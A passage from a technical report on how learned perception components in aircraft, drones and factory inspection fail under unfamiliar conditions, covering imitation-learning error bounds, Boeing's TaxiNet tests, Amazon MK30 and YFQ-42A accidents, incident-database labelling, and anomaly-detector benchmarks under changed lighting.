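This failure has little effect on accuracy in the usual benchmark. Only 3.6% of the test buildings differ from their neighbours in this way, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose at most 3.6 percentage points. The proportion can be much higher in operation. Among damaged buildings, 10% had mostly intact surroundings in the benchmark's non-flood events, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

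Adding composite images to the training data did not correct this error. Other researchers had pasted single damaged buildings into intact scenes and retrained a model on the results. Guo and colleagues found that the retrained model detected 88% of such composites but did no better than before on real buildings that differed from their neighbours, apparently because it had learned what a pasted building looks like.

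### Errors that change the next input

Developers often assume that training and operating data are independent draws from one distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. In a feedback loop, the component's own mistakes can break this assumption. A controller's output moves the aircraft or robot, and the camera with it, so an error can change the images the component receives next. When a model inspects castings on a conveyor, by contrast, an error on one casting does not affect the image of the next.

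The effect is easiest to analyse in imitation learning, where engineers record an expert at the controls and train a network to choose the same action in the same situation. Consider a run of $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the network departs from the expert's action at step $t$, measured in the situations the expert gets into, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average over all steps. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected number would be $T\varepsilon$. In a loop, the first mistake may lead to a situation that the expert never got into and never demonstrated. Nothing in the training limits the error there, so in the worst case the network is wrong at every remaining step. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a first mistake costs at most $T$, and the expected extra cost compared with the expert satisfies

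$$J(\text{network})-J(\text{expert})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,T=T^2\varepsilon$$

At ten steering commands a second, a 30-second run has 300 steps. With an error probability of one in 10,000 per step, the first calculation gives 0.03 expected mistakes and the second gives a total penalty of at most 9.

This is an upper limit, and a system that drifts back on course after a mistake will do far better. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the inability to get back on course. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which the growth is quadratic, so no smaller general bound exists for this kind of training. A popular remedy is to let the network drive, then ask the expert what to do in the situations the network reached. This helps where an expert could recover, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits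 of Imitation Learning* proves that it does not improve the worst case.

The bound also assumes that an action either matches the expert's or does not. That works for a choice between "climb" and "descend", but a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. For continuous actions like steering, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some systems the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, however long the expert's demonstrations are. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, one centimetre becomes about 1.2 metres after 50 steps. The same problem affects robot arms that learn from demonstrations.

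### TaxiNet

A loop can carry errors forward even when a programmer wrote the controller. TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network receives images from a camera on the right wing and estimates two quantities: the aircraft's sideways distance $p$ from the centreline and the angle $\theta$ between its heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller converts the estimates into a steering angle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the motion for a version with a smaller network. Written for one time step of length $\delta$, it is

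$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\delta\,v\sin\theta_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\delta\,\frac{v}{L}\tan\!\big(-0.74\,\hat p_t-0.44\,\hat\theta_t\big)$$

Here $v$ is the taxi speed of 5 metres per second, $L$ is the distance between the front and rear wheels, and the hats mark the network's estimates. The steering term does not include the true position, so if the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right, the controller will steer it to 2 metres left of the centreline and keep it there, even if every other part works perfectly.

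In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an early TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that varies the simulated conditions and records how close each run comes to breaking a stated requirement. Boeing gave them the network without describing its training images, so they did not know which conditions the images left out. Each 30-second run took place in daylight hours, with varying cloud and rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. It had to get within 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and stay there.

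It did this in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Fremont and colleagues then repeated failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. All of the repeated runs passed, so the network had caused the failures.

The aircraft consistently failed to track the line in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated from hour to hour, even though the images were bright, and it was steadier under cloud. The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. Tyre marks made almost no difference.

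They then trained new networks on the same number of images, chosen differently.

| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the full range of test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Draws spread evenly over that range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

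Wider coverage removed the dependence on time of day and cloud but did not fix the trouble at the intersection. The extra weight helped there, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres, and performance on the rest of the runway got worse. When the team trained the 82% network further with 20% more images, all showing the intersection, its success rate fell to 73%. Adding the same number of general images instead raised it to 85%.

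That was a simple 2020 prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy, so its percentages are a poor guide to present systems, but the sensitivity to light has persisted. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided a Boeing set of TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. Errors on the dark images tended to be in one direction. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the right answer 499 times and reported one particular heading error 621 times. A bias like that pushes the aircraft steadily off the line, whereas errors in random directions would partly cancel.

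Watson and colleagues put these error rates into a model of the whole loop and calculated the chance of straying too far from the centreline within 40 steps. For an aircraft that very probably started centred and straight, that chance was at most 3% in bright conditions throughout, 32% if darkness fell halfway, and 55% in the dark throughout. Pooling all the images gave 31%, which greatly overstates the risk by day and understates it by night. These figures may be off, because the model draws a new estimate at every step, whereas a real error would tend to persist because successive frames of the same dark runway look alike.

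### Why a second copy does not help

Aircraft carry spares of many parts because two pumps, for example, seldom fail at the same time. But if a network produces a wrong corner from an image, a copy with the same weights will produce the same wrong corner from that image, with the same high confidence. Adding a third copy and taking a majority vote cannot correct the error. Comparing the copies does catch a damaged processor or corrupted memory, which is a reason to have more than one computer, but it cannot catch an error in what the network has learned.

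Giving each copy of the model its own camera helps a little, because copies with slightly different views may disagree about an image near the edge of the model scope. But both cameras film the same dark runway, so both copies can still make the same error. Across a fleet, a low sun over one airport could likewise cause errors in every aircraft that lands there that evening with the same software version, which would be a common-cause failure even though no part is broken.

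Training different networks is better, but how much better depends on where the blind spot comes from. The nine damage models of Guo and colleagues had very different designs but still learned the same shortcut, because it was in their shared training data. The detectors of unusual images in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) all relied on wrong features in some cases, but each did so in its own way, and combining them reduced the effect.

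Checks within a single network have a similar limit. Valentin and colleagues compare the predicted runway corners with the known shape of the runway. If the network places the far end 184 metres too close, no camera position fits all four corners, and the check detects the error. The check works less well when the corner errors are more alike. If all the corners are wrong in a way that matches some other aircraft position, the geometry is consistent and the check misses the error.

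### Do larger pretrained models remove the problem?

Engineers now usually start with a vision network already trained on a huge general collection of images and adjust it with a smaller set of their own. Pretraining on millions of varied images should leave a network with fewer blind spots, and some results support this. In Valentin and colleagues' runway system, the average corner error fell from 0.80 pixels with the smallest pretrained network to 0.50 with the largest, though the test images were drawn at random from the same dataset as the training images. In Kauffmann and colleagues' inspection test, a detector built on pretrained features lost 0.07 on a combined accuracy score when the resizing routine changed, while the plain pixel comparison lost 0.12.

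Night landings show the extent of this benefit. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a study with Airbus, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) took a detector pretrained on everyday photographs and adjusted it with 1,000 real daytime images of runways. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for finding runways and drawing accurate boxes around them. At airports absent from training, the detector scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 by night. Training it on simulator images instead, half of them night scenes, raised the night score to 43.2. The best mixture of real and simulated images reached 43.8 at night and 67.5 by day. Most of the improvement at night came from someone anticipating night landings and including night scenes in the training images. Similarly, among Bougacha and colleagues' runway detectors, the one trained on all five image sources had the best average,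 and leaving out any source lowered it.

Pretraining can also introduce its own shortcuts. CLIP, an older OpenAI model, learned from pictures and their captions, so text inside a picture was often useful to it. Kauffmann and colleagues built a truck classifier on CLIP, and its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they put the same logo on every picture. A network of the same design trained only on labelled pictures lost 0.6 percentage points. One of Guo and colleagues' nine models also used a large pretrained network, and it depended on the neighbourhood like the other eight.

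On this evidence, pretraining widens the model scope, sometimes by a lot, but leaves the mechanisms that cause confident errors in place. The networks in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, and much larger ones may widen it further. The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not cover many of the newer designs, which rescale their numbers inside each layer, but nothing built into those designs lowers their confidence on unfamiliar images either. Pretraining also makes shared errors more likely, because two companies that start from the same public network may sell inspection stations with the same blind spot, even if they have never shared any code or training images.

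## Accidents in aviation and space, and which of them were failures of learning

Researchers traced TaxiNet's failures to its neural network by repeating the same test with one part changed. Accident investigators have only a single event, the wreckage and whatever data the operator kept. News outlets and incident databases have nevertheless attributed several recent crashes of pilotless aircraft to artificial intelligence. No investigator has publicly shown that a learned component caused any of the accidents below. Several happened in conditions that the designers had not allowed for. Learned components tend to fail in such conditions too, so it is easy to confuse a failure of learning with another kind of design failure.

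### How to attribute an accident to learning

For each accident, it helps to ask whether anyone has shown that a learned component was involved, whether conditions fell outside what the designers had assumed, and which safeguard was missing.

To blame a learned component for an accident, investigators must show that the aircraft had one whose output could affect what went wrong, that this output was wrong at the time, and that the right output would have prevented the accident. The TaxiNet reruns established all three. After a real crash, investigators can do something similar if the operator has kept the camera images and the exact version of the network. They can run the images through the network again, compare the output with what was really there, and simulate the rest of the flight with corrected values. To blame unfamiliar conditions, they also need to know what was in the training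 data.

None of these findings follows from the fact that an aircraft flew itself, because hand-written software can also follow a route, hold an altitude and land. But a lack of findings doesn't rule out a failure of the learned component. Companies rarely publish which parts of their software they trained, so in many cases nobody outside the company knows.

### Two drones that cut their own power

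Amazon's delivery service, Prime Air, flies the MK30, a six-propeller drone that takes off vertically and then cruises on wings. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s were making test flights at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), one drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and cut power to all its propellers 217 feet up. Four minutes later, the other did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes less than four seconds, which leaves little time to recover.

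The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and determines their probable cause. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which contains a copy of the NTSB record, lists the probable cause of these crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power.

The sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that their lidar gave false readings. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report as saying there was no rain in the area that day. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, also reported that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. Rain can cause such errors because lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. From 217 feet, a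 pulse takes about 440 billionths of a second to reach the ground and return, but a reflection from a droplet one metre below the sensor returns in about 7 billionths. Software that accepts the early reflection will compute an altitude of one metre.

RecallCheck's copy of the record gives the weather as "VMC", or visual meteorological conditions. This doesn't show whether it was raining, because the code describes visibility and distance from cloud, and a pilot can have enough of both in light rain. The update may have made the lidar more sensitive to rain, but something else may have set it off that morning. The probable cause does not mention rain either, so it is best to treat the faulty update as established but the rain as unproven.

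There is also a dispute about the removal of the landing switches. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two metal prongs on its underside that were pushed in on landing. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors detected one. Under that rule, a false lidar reading in mid-air would not have been enough, because both prongs would still have been extended. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. The company called Bloomberg's reporting misleading, and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

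In December 2024, the MK30 lacked an independent check that it had landed before its motors stopped. Amazon's remedy supports this diagnosis. The company said that it now uses several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which is the protection the prongs gave the MK27. Amazon is right that a mechanical switch can fail too, and nobody has published a test of the old arrangement on the new drone.

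No published finding suggests that a learned component was involved. A lidar altimeter needs no training, and a changed threshold in hand-written code could have produced the same result. Amazon declined to describe how its altitude sensing works, so a trained network can't be ruled out. Two drones running the same update failed within minutes of each other, which is a common-cause failure whether or not the software was learned.

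Amazon paused commercial deliveries in January 2025 but said the crashes were not the main reason. It had found that dust in the air around Phoenix could disturb the altitude sensors and, in "extremely rare cases", cause a wrong altitude reading. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing in March, and deliveries resumed in April. The dust is better evidence than the rain that a design assumption failed, because Amazon itself reported the problem and, according to FLYING, discovered it only after it began flying in the desert. The designers of the sensing system had not adequately allowed for dusty air, but it would be wrong to call it an out-of-distribution input, because without a trained model there is no training distribution.

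### The crane at Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Both caught fire on the ground, and nobody was hurt. The times come from the NTSB narrative for each drone, as copied by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
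| 07:30 to 08:00 | A construction crew erects the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it about 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon's crews made these scans twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The procedure relied on nothing tall appearing in the roughly five hours between scans, but a mobile crane can go up in half an hour. The drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet. Even if both figures were exact, the drones would have cleared the boom by only about three feet.

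The figures are not exact, because the operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 in its last four seconds of data, and FLYING says it is unclear whether this was before or after the impact. Both drones were heading east, and the second one's data ended east of the crane, so it was probably falling after hitting the boom.

The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data had stopped. A rule that grounds the fleet when a drone disappears without explanation would have prevented the second collision, whatever had caused the first.

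The weather was calm and clear, with ten miles of visibility, so a camera should have had a good view of the crane. FLYING describes an onboard perception system that finds a clear spot when the drone has to land early. The NTSB narratives do not mention this system or indicate whether the drone was meant to detect cranes while cruising. The accident was a failure of learning if a trained detector was running along the route and missed the boom, but if there was no such detector, the drone was relying on an outdated scan.

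Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon stopped flights there on a Thursday and planned to resume them the next day. After an internal review, Amazon told Reuters that it was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones", according to InsideHook's *The FAA Is Investigating Multiple Amazon Drone Crashes*. The pilots' association AOPA argued that two crashes into one obstacle suggested a systemic problem. Amazon and AOPA can both be right, since each drone may have worked as designed within an operation that had no way of learning about a new crane.

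Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the NTSB made the investigation Class 3, a level meant to identify underlying safety issues. A copy of the record from August 2026 was still a factual report and gave no probable cause.

### Two cables and an apartment block

Three more MK30 accidents followed. On 18 November 2025, a drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone finds a clear spot and lands there. In early February 2026, another drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reported that Amazon and the FAA were still looking for the cause.

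The accident of 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, was much like the one in Waco. The drone had just delivered a bottle of shampoo (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*, CNN). According to Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*, it struck a fibre-optic cable on the way up, lost a propeller and hit a neighbour's garage. The customer had seen that it was under a wire and about to rise into it. *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident's Garage* (Daleo, 2026) describes the obstacle as a power line. This may be because the drone became tangled in power lines after hitting the cable, as The Machine Record's register entry, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, reports.

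The cable strikes are the most likely of these accidents to involve a learned component, because judging whether a backyard is clear is the kind of perception task engineers train networks to do. But neither Amazon nor an investigator has said what the drones' perception system detected. The camera's resolution could also be the cause. A cable one centimetre thick, seen from ten metres away, covers about 0.001 radians. In a camera with 1,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, each pixel covers about 0.0016 radians, so the cable is thinner than one pixel and a detector may miss it, whether engineers trained the detector or wrote it by hand.

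Each of these drones descended close to the cable and then climbed into it. The drones therefore needed either a reliable check for wires above the delivery point or a climb that retraced a path already known to be clear. The FAA is investigating the Michigan crash, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the NTSB is too.

### A new autopilot on a pilotless fighter

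On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is building for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May after a joint review with the Air Force.

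The company's president, David Alexander, said the fault was in a newly designed autopilot for hard manoeuvring, which had made only about 43 flights (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The company's standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours on slower drones, but those hours are not evidence about the new one.

Trimble calls the new design a "non-linear inversion autopilot". This probably means nonlinear dynamic inversion, a standard technique that needs no training data. The controller contains a physical model of the aircraft and works backwards from the motion it wants to the control deflection that should produce it. In simplified form, the pitch acceleration $\dot q$ depends on the turning moment $M$ from the airflow, the deflection $\delta$, the effectiveness $B$ of the control surface and the aircraft's resistance to turning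 $I$:

$$\dot q=\frac{M+B\,\delta}{I}$$

The controller has only an estimate $\hat M$ of the moment, so it chooses

$$\delta=\frac{I\,\dot q_{\text{wanted}}-\hat M}{B}$$

and the aircraft responds with

$$\dot q=\dot q_{\text{wanted}}+\frac{M-\hat M}{I}$$

If the estimate is right, the aircraft responds as commanded, but an error in the assumed centre of gravity makes the estimate wrong. Take a hypothetical five-tonne aircraft in level flight, with lift of about 49,000 newtons. Misplacing the centre of gravity by 10 centimetres produces an error of about 4,900 newton-metres in the pitching moment. If the aircraft's moment of inertia in pitch is 20,000 kilogram square metres, this error changes the pitch rate by roughly 14 degrees per second every second until feedback corrects it. Close to the ground, there may not be enough time for that correction.

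Neither the company nor Alexander mentions machine learning. Engineers have added neural networks to controllers of this type in research aircraft, so the controller's name alone doesn't rule out machine learning, but a wrong figure for weight and balance is an ordinary engineering mistake. Nothing in the public statements suggests that unusual outside conditions contributed. An independent check of the weight figures or a simpler backup control mode might have saved the aircraft, but nobody has published enough detail to tell.

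### Surprises for hand-written software

Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, had a conventional failure that closely resembled a failure of learning. It navigated with a downward-facing camera. Its software tracked small ground features, such as pebbles, from frame to frame and combined their apparent motion with height and motion-sensor readings to estimate the helicopter's speed. At a height of 10 metres, a pebble that appears to shift by 0.01 radians in a tenth of a second implies a speed of one metre per second. Programmers wrote this procedure by hand, and it contained no trained network.

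NASA's engineers had designed Ingenuity's navigation system for flat ground with plenty of texture, and had planned at most five flights. On its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, the helicopter was over steep, almost featureless ripples of sand. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to follow. NASA concluded that the helicopter most likely landed on a slope with too much sideways speed, and that the sudden tilt overloaded its rotor blades and snapped them. If the software had been a neural network trained on pebbly ground, engineers would have called the sand out-of-distribution. Ingenuity had no second way of measuring its sideways speed that did not depend on the texture of the ground.

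The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996 because of software reused from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster, so the conversion failed and the guidance computer shut down. Its backup ran the same program and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, so switching it off then would have saved the rocket.

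The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. MCAS, which used conventional software rather than machine learning, pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. It had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, and that rating allowed the design to depend on one sensor. Boeing's later version compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act.

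Any kind of software can therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions, and some remedies apply to both conventional software and machine learning. The faults in Ariane 5 and MCAS were easier to find afterwards than a fault in a neural network, because a reviewer could point to the conversion that overflowed in Ariane 5 and the decision to rely on one sensor in MCAS.

### What the incident databases count

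The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry on the Richardson crash, *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026), states, "The drone is an AI system as it performs autonomous delivery tasks." By that reasoning, Ingenuity and Garmin Autoland would be AI systems too. The label may be correct under the OECD's broad definition of AI, which can include hand-written logic, but it can't be used to count failures of learning.

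The OECD's entry on the YFQ-42A, *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California*, refers to an investigation into "the AI system's malfunction". General Atomics blamed the autopilot's weight calculation, and in its statement the company treats mission autonomy software as something customers can add to the aircraft. Anyone writing the entry from early news reports could hardly have distinguished the autopilot from that software, but a researcher who relies on the entry's label will count the crash as an AI failure.

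The monitor also contains details that other sources dispute. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* attributes the December 2024 crashes to an "AI malfunction" in which the lidar mistook rain for the ground. The entry repeats Bloomberg's account, which had already spread through headlines such as DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), but omits the NTSB's finding about the weather. An earlier entry, OECD's *Amazon Halts Drone Deliveries After Crashes* (2025), appears to cover the same two crashes, so anyone adding up entries may count them twice. For Richardson, the monitor lists a small grass fire, but AVweb reported that officials found no fire.

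The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, and marks these summaries as AI-generated. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but each one needs checking against an investigator's report. The Machine Record, which covers commercial robots, makes this easier by stating how well established each case is. Its Michigan entry is labelled as resting on press reports, with no regulator's document yet. Neither database has a field that separates trained components from hand-written ones. The NTSB record that RecallCheck copied also lacks one, though it lists the weather and the light.

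### Does a short list of accidents mean safety?

If no accident here counts as a proven failure of learning, it is tempting to conclude that learned components are safe in flight. That depends on how many accidents the public record would contain if they were not. Let $N$ be the number of flights in which a learned component could cause an accident, and $p$ the chance per flight that it does. Let $r$ be the chance that somebody investigates the accident publicly, and $q$ the chance that the investigation identifies the component. The expected number of proven cases is

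$$E=N\,p\,r\,q$$

Suppose a learned component causes one crash in every 10,000 such flights, so 20,000 flights produce two crashes. If investigators publicly examine half of all crashes and identify the learned component as the cause in one in five of those it caused, the expected number of proven cases is 0.2, and the chance of having none on record is about 82%. But at the same crash rate, a delivery service with 6,000 flights a day would lose about four drones a week.

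Learned components perform almost none of an airliner's safety functions, so $N$ is close to zero for airliners and a clean record is weak evidence of the components' safety. Delivery drones have far more exposure. Amazon told CNN in November 2026 that Prime Air makes nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, or about 180,000 a month. If the Michigan crash was the only one that month, the accident rate was far lower than in the example. But a year earlier, FLYING could report only that Prime Air had passed 100 deliveries in 2023 and had given no update since. Without a total for the period in between, nobody outside the company can calculate an overall accident rate for the drones, let alone for any learned component in them.

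The values of $r$ and $q$ are probably low as well. The NTSB classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it. Investigators did not travel to the scene when an MK30 crashed in a February 2025 test of its contingency landing (NTSB, 2025). Errors that a fallback catches may never reach a public record, although they would best show how often learned components go wrong.

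These accident records do not show that learned components are dangerous, because the same gaps in reporting also hide flights in which a network detected an obstacle that hand-written software would have missed. The records could support a conclusion about safety if operators published their flight totals and kept the images and network outputs from each accident for investigators. Until then, most of the evidence has to come from tests.

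In the table, "not shown" means that no public finding identifies a learned component as a cause.

| Accident | Learned component involved? | Design assumption broken | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MK30, Pendleton, December 2024 | Not shown | Altitude readings would stay reliable after the update; role of rain disputed | Independent confirmation of landing before the motors stop |
| MK30, Tolleson, October 2025 | Not shown; no probable cause as of August 2026 | No tall obstacle would appear between scans | Up-to-date obstacle information; a halt to flights after the first loss |
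| MK30 cable strikes, Waco and Huntington Woods, November 2025 and 2026 | Not shown, but plausible | The way up from the delivery point would be clear | Reliable detection of wires, or a climb along a path known to be clear |
| MK30, Richardson, February 2026 | Not shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| YFQ-42A, April 2026 | Not shown; maker blames an autopilot calculation | None reported | Possibly an independent check of weight and balance |
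| Ingenuity, January 2024 | No, hand-written software | The ground would be flat and have visible texture | A second measurement of sideways speed |
| Ariane 5, June 1996 | No, hand-written software | Sideways speed would stay within Ariane 4's range | Protection against overflow; a backup with different software |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No, hand-written software | Pilots would counter a false activation within seconds | Comparison of two sensors; limits on the software's authority |

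## Visual inspection when light, camera or product changes

Accident records contain little information about learned components. Factory inspection provides better evidence because researchers can photograph the same part twice and change only the lamp. Most of this evidence concerns anomaly detectors, which are inspection systems trained only on pictures of good parts. They flag anything that looks different from those pictures, so they can flag good parts when the lamp, camera position or surface finish changes.

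### How PatchCore judges a part

PatchCore, which Karsten Roth and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a widely used anomaly detector. An engineer runs pictures of good parts through a network already trained on everyday photographs. The network's middle layers divide each picture into a grid of patches and describe each patch with a feature, a long list of numbers that reflects its edges, texture and colour. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels typically gives 1,024 patches, so 200 pictures give about 205,000 features.

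Many of these are nearly identical, so PatchCore stores a smaller set, called the memory bank. It chooses the bank $\mathcal M$ from all the features $Z$ so that no discarded feature lies far from a stored one. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, write this as

$$\mathcal M=\arg\min_{\mathcal M\subset Z,\;|\mathcal M|\le N}\;\max_{z\in Z}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert m-z\rVert$$

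where $N$ is the largest number of features the engineer wants to store. When a new part arrives, PatchCore measures the distance from each of its patches $z_p$ to the nearest stored feature. The part's score is the largest of these distances, and the station rejects the part if the score exceeds a threshold:

$$s=\max_{p}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert z_p-m\rVert$$

Suppose each feature had only two numbers, brightness and roughness, and the bank held (2, 1) for a smooth machined surface. A good part in the same light gives (2, 1) and scores 0. A scratch gives (2, 4) and scores 3, so a threshold of 2 separates them. A brighter lamp raises both brightness values to 9. The good part now scores 7 and the scratched one scores $\sqrt{7^2+3^2}$, or about 7.6, so the station rejects both. The gap between them has shrunk from 3 to 0.6, so once parts vary a little, no new threshold will separate them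 reliably. Liao and colleagues describe the same pattern when test images differ from the training images, with scores rising overall but by different amounts from patch to patch.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for rejecting a part, so if a change in lighting raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same even if the station began rejecting every part.

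AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, measures how well a detector locates defects. At each threshold, researchers calculate the share of each defect's pixels that the detector flags, then average over defects, so a pinhole counts as much as a long crack. AU-PRO is the mean of this average over false-alarm rates from zero up to a limit, usually 30% of the good pixels. Some newer tests stop at 5%, because an image with 30% of its good pixels wrongly flagged is of little use to an inspector.

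### Harder parts or different light?

The standard benchmark for visual defect detection, MVTec AD (2019), contains photographs of 15 categories of object and texture, taken under controlled conditions. PatchCore, a defect-detection method, has an image AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD but 71.0% on AeBAD-S, a set of photographs of aero-engine blades in which the background, lighting and viewpoint differ between training and test. It therefore rates a good part as more anomalous than a defective one in about 1% of such pairs on MVTec AD and 29% on AeBAD-S.

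*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents eight inspection tasks with more than 8,000 images, including transparent objects, overlapping objects and extremely small defects. PatchCore shows a similar fall on this newer benchmark, from an AU-PRO of 92.7% on MVTec AD to 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) quotes both comparisons but warns that the benchmarks also differ in their products, defects and difficulty. For example, a tiny flaw in a clear glass vial would be harder to find than a broken bottle neck even under the same lighting.

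MVTec AD 2 has two hidden test sets for a controlled comparison of lighting. According to MVTec, both show the same scenes, one in the regular lighting and the other in varied lighting. The table gives AU-PRO up to 5% false alarms, from figures collected in *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026). EfficientAD is a detector designed for speed, and INP-Former reconstructs each image from normal features and flags whatever it reconstructs badly.

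| Detector and image width | Regular light | Mixed light |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, 256 pixels | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| PatchCore, 512 pixels | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| EfficientAD, 256 pixels | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| EfficientAD, 512 pixels | 40.0% | 25.3% |
| INP-Former, 392 pixels | 37.1% | 34.0% |

Mixed lighting lowered PatchCore's score by 3 to 6 points, far less than the 39-point gap between the two benchmarks. The benchmarks use different limits on false alarms, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from harder inspection tasks. EfficientAD lost more than a third of its score under mixed lighting, and *SuperAD* (2025) reports a 51% loss for another detector, MSFlow. Sharper images raised the scores of PatchCore and EfficientAD, but both still scored lower when the lighting changed. These losses understate the effect of new lighting, because the mixed set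 still includes some images taken in the regular lighting.

In matched tests of the same INP-Former model, underexposure reduced AU-PRO from 34.4% to 31.4%, while overexposure reduced it only to 34.2%. Scores may even be higher in changed lighting. For one kind of object, *Robust AD* (Pemula, 2025) lists PatchCore's AUROC as 87.9% in what appear to be the original conditions and 96.6% in changed lighting, possibly just because the defects in the second set were easier to see.

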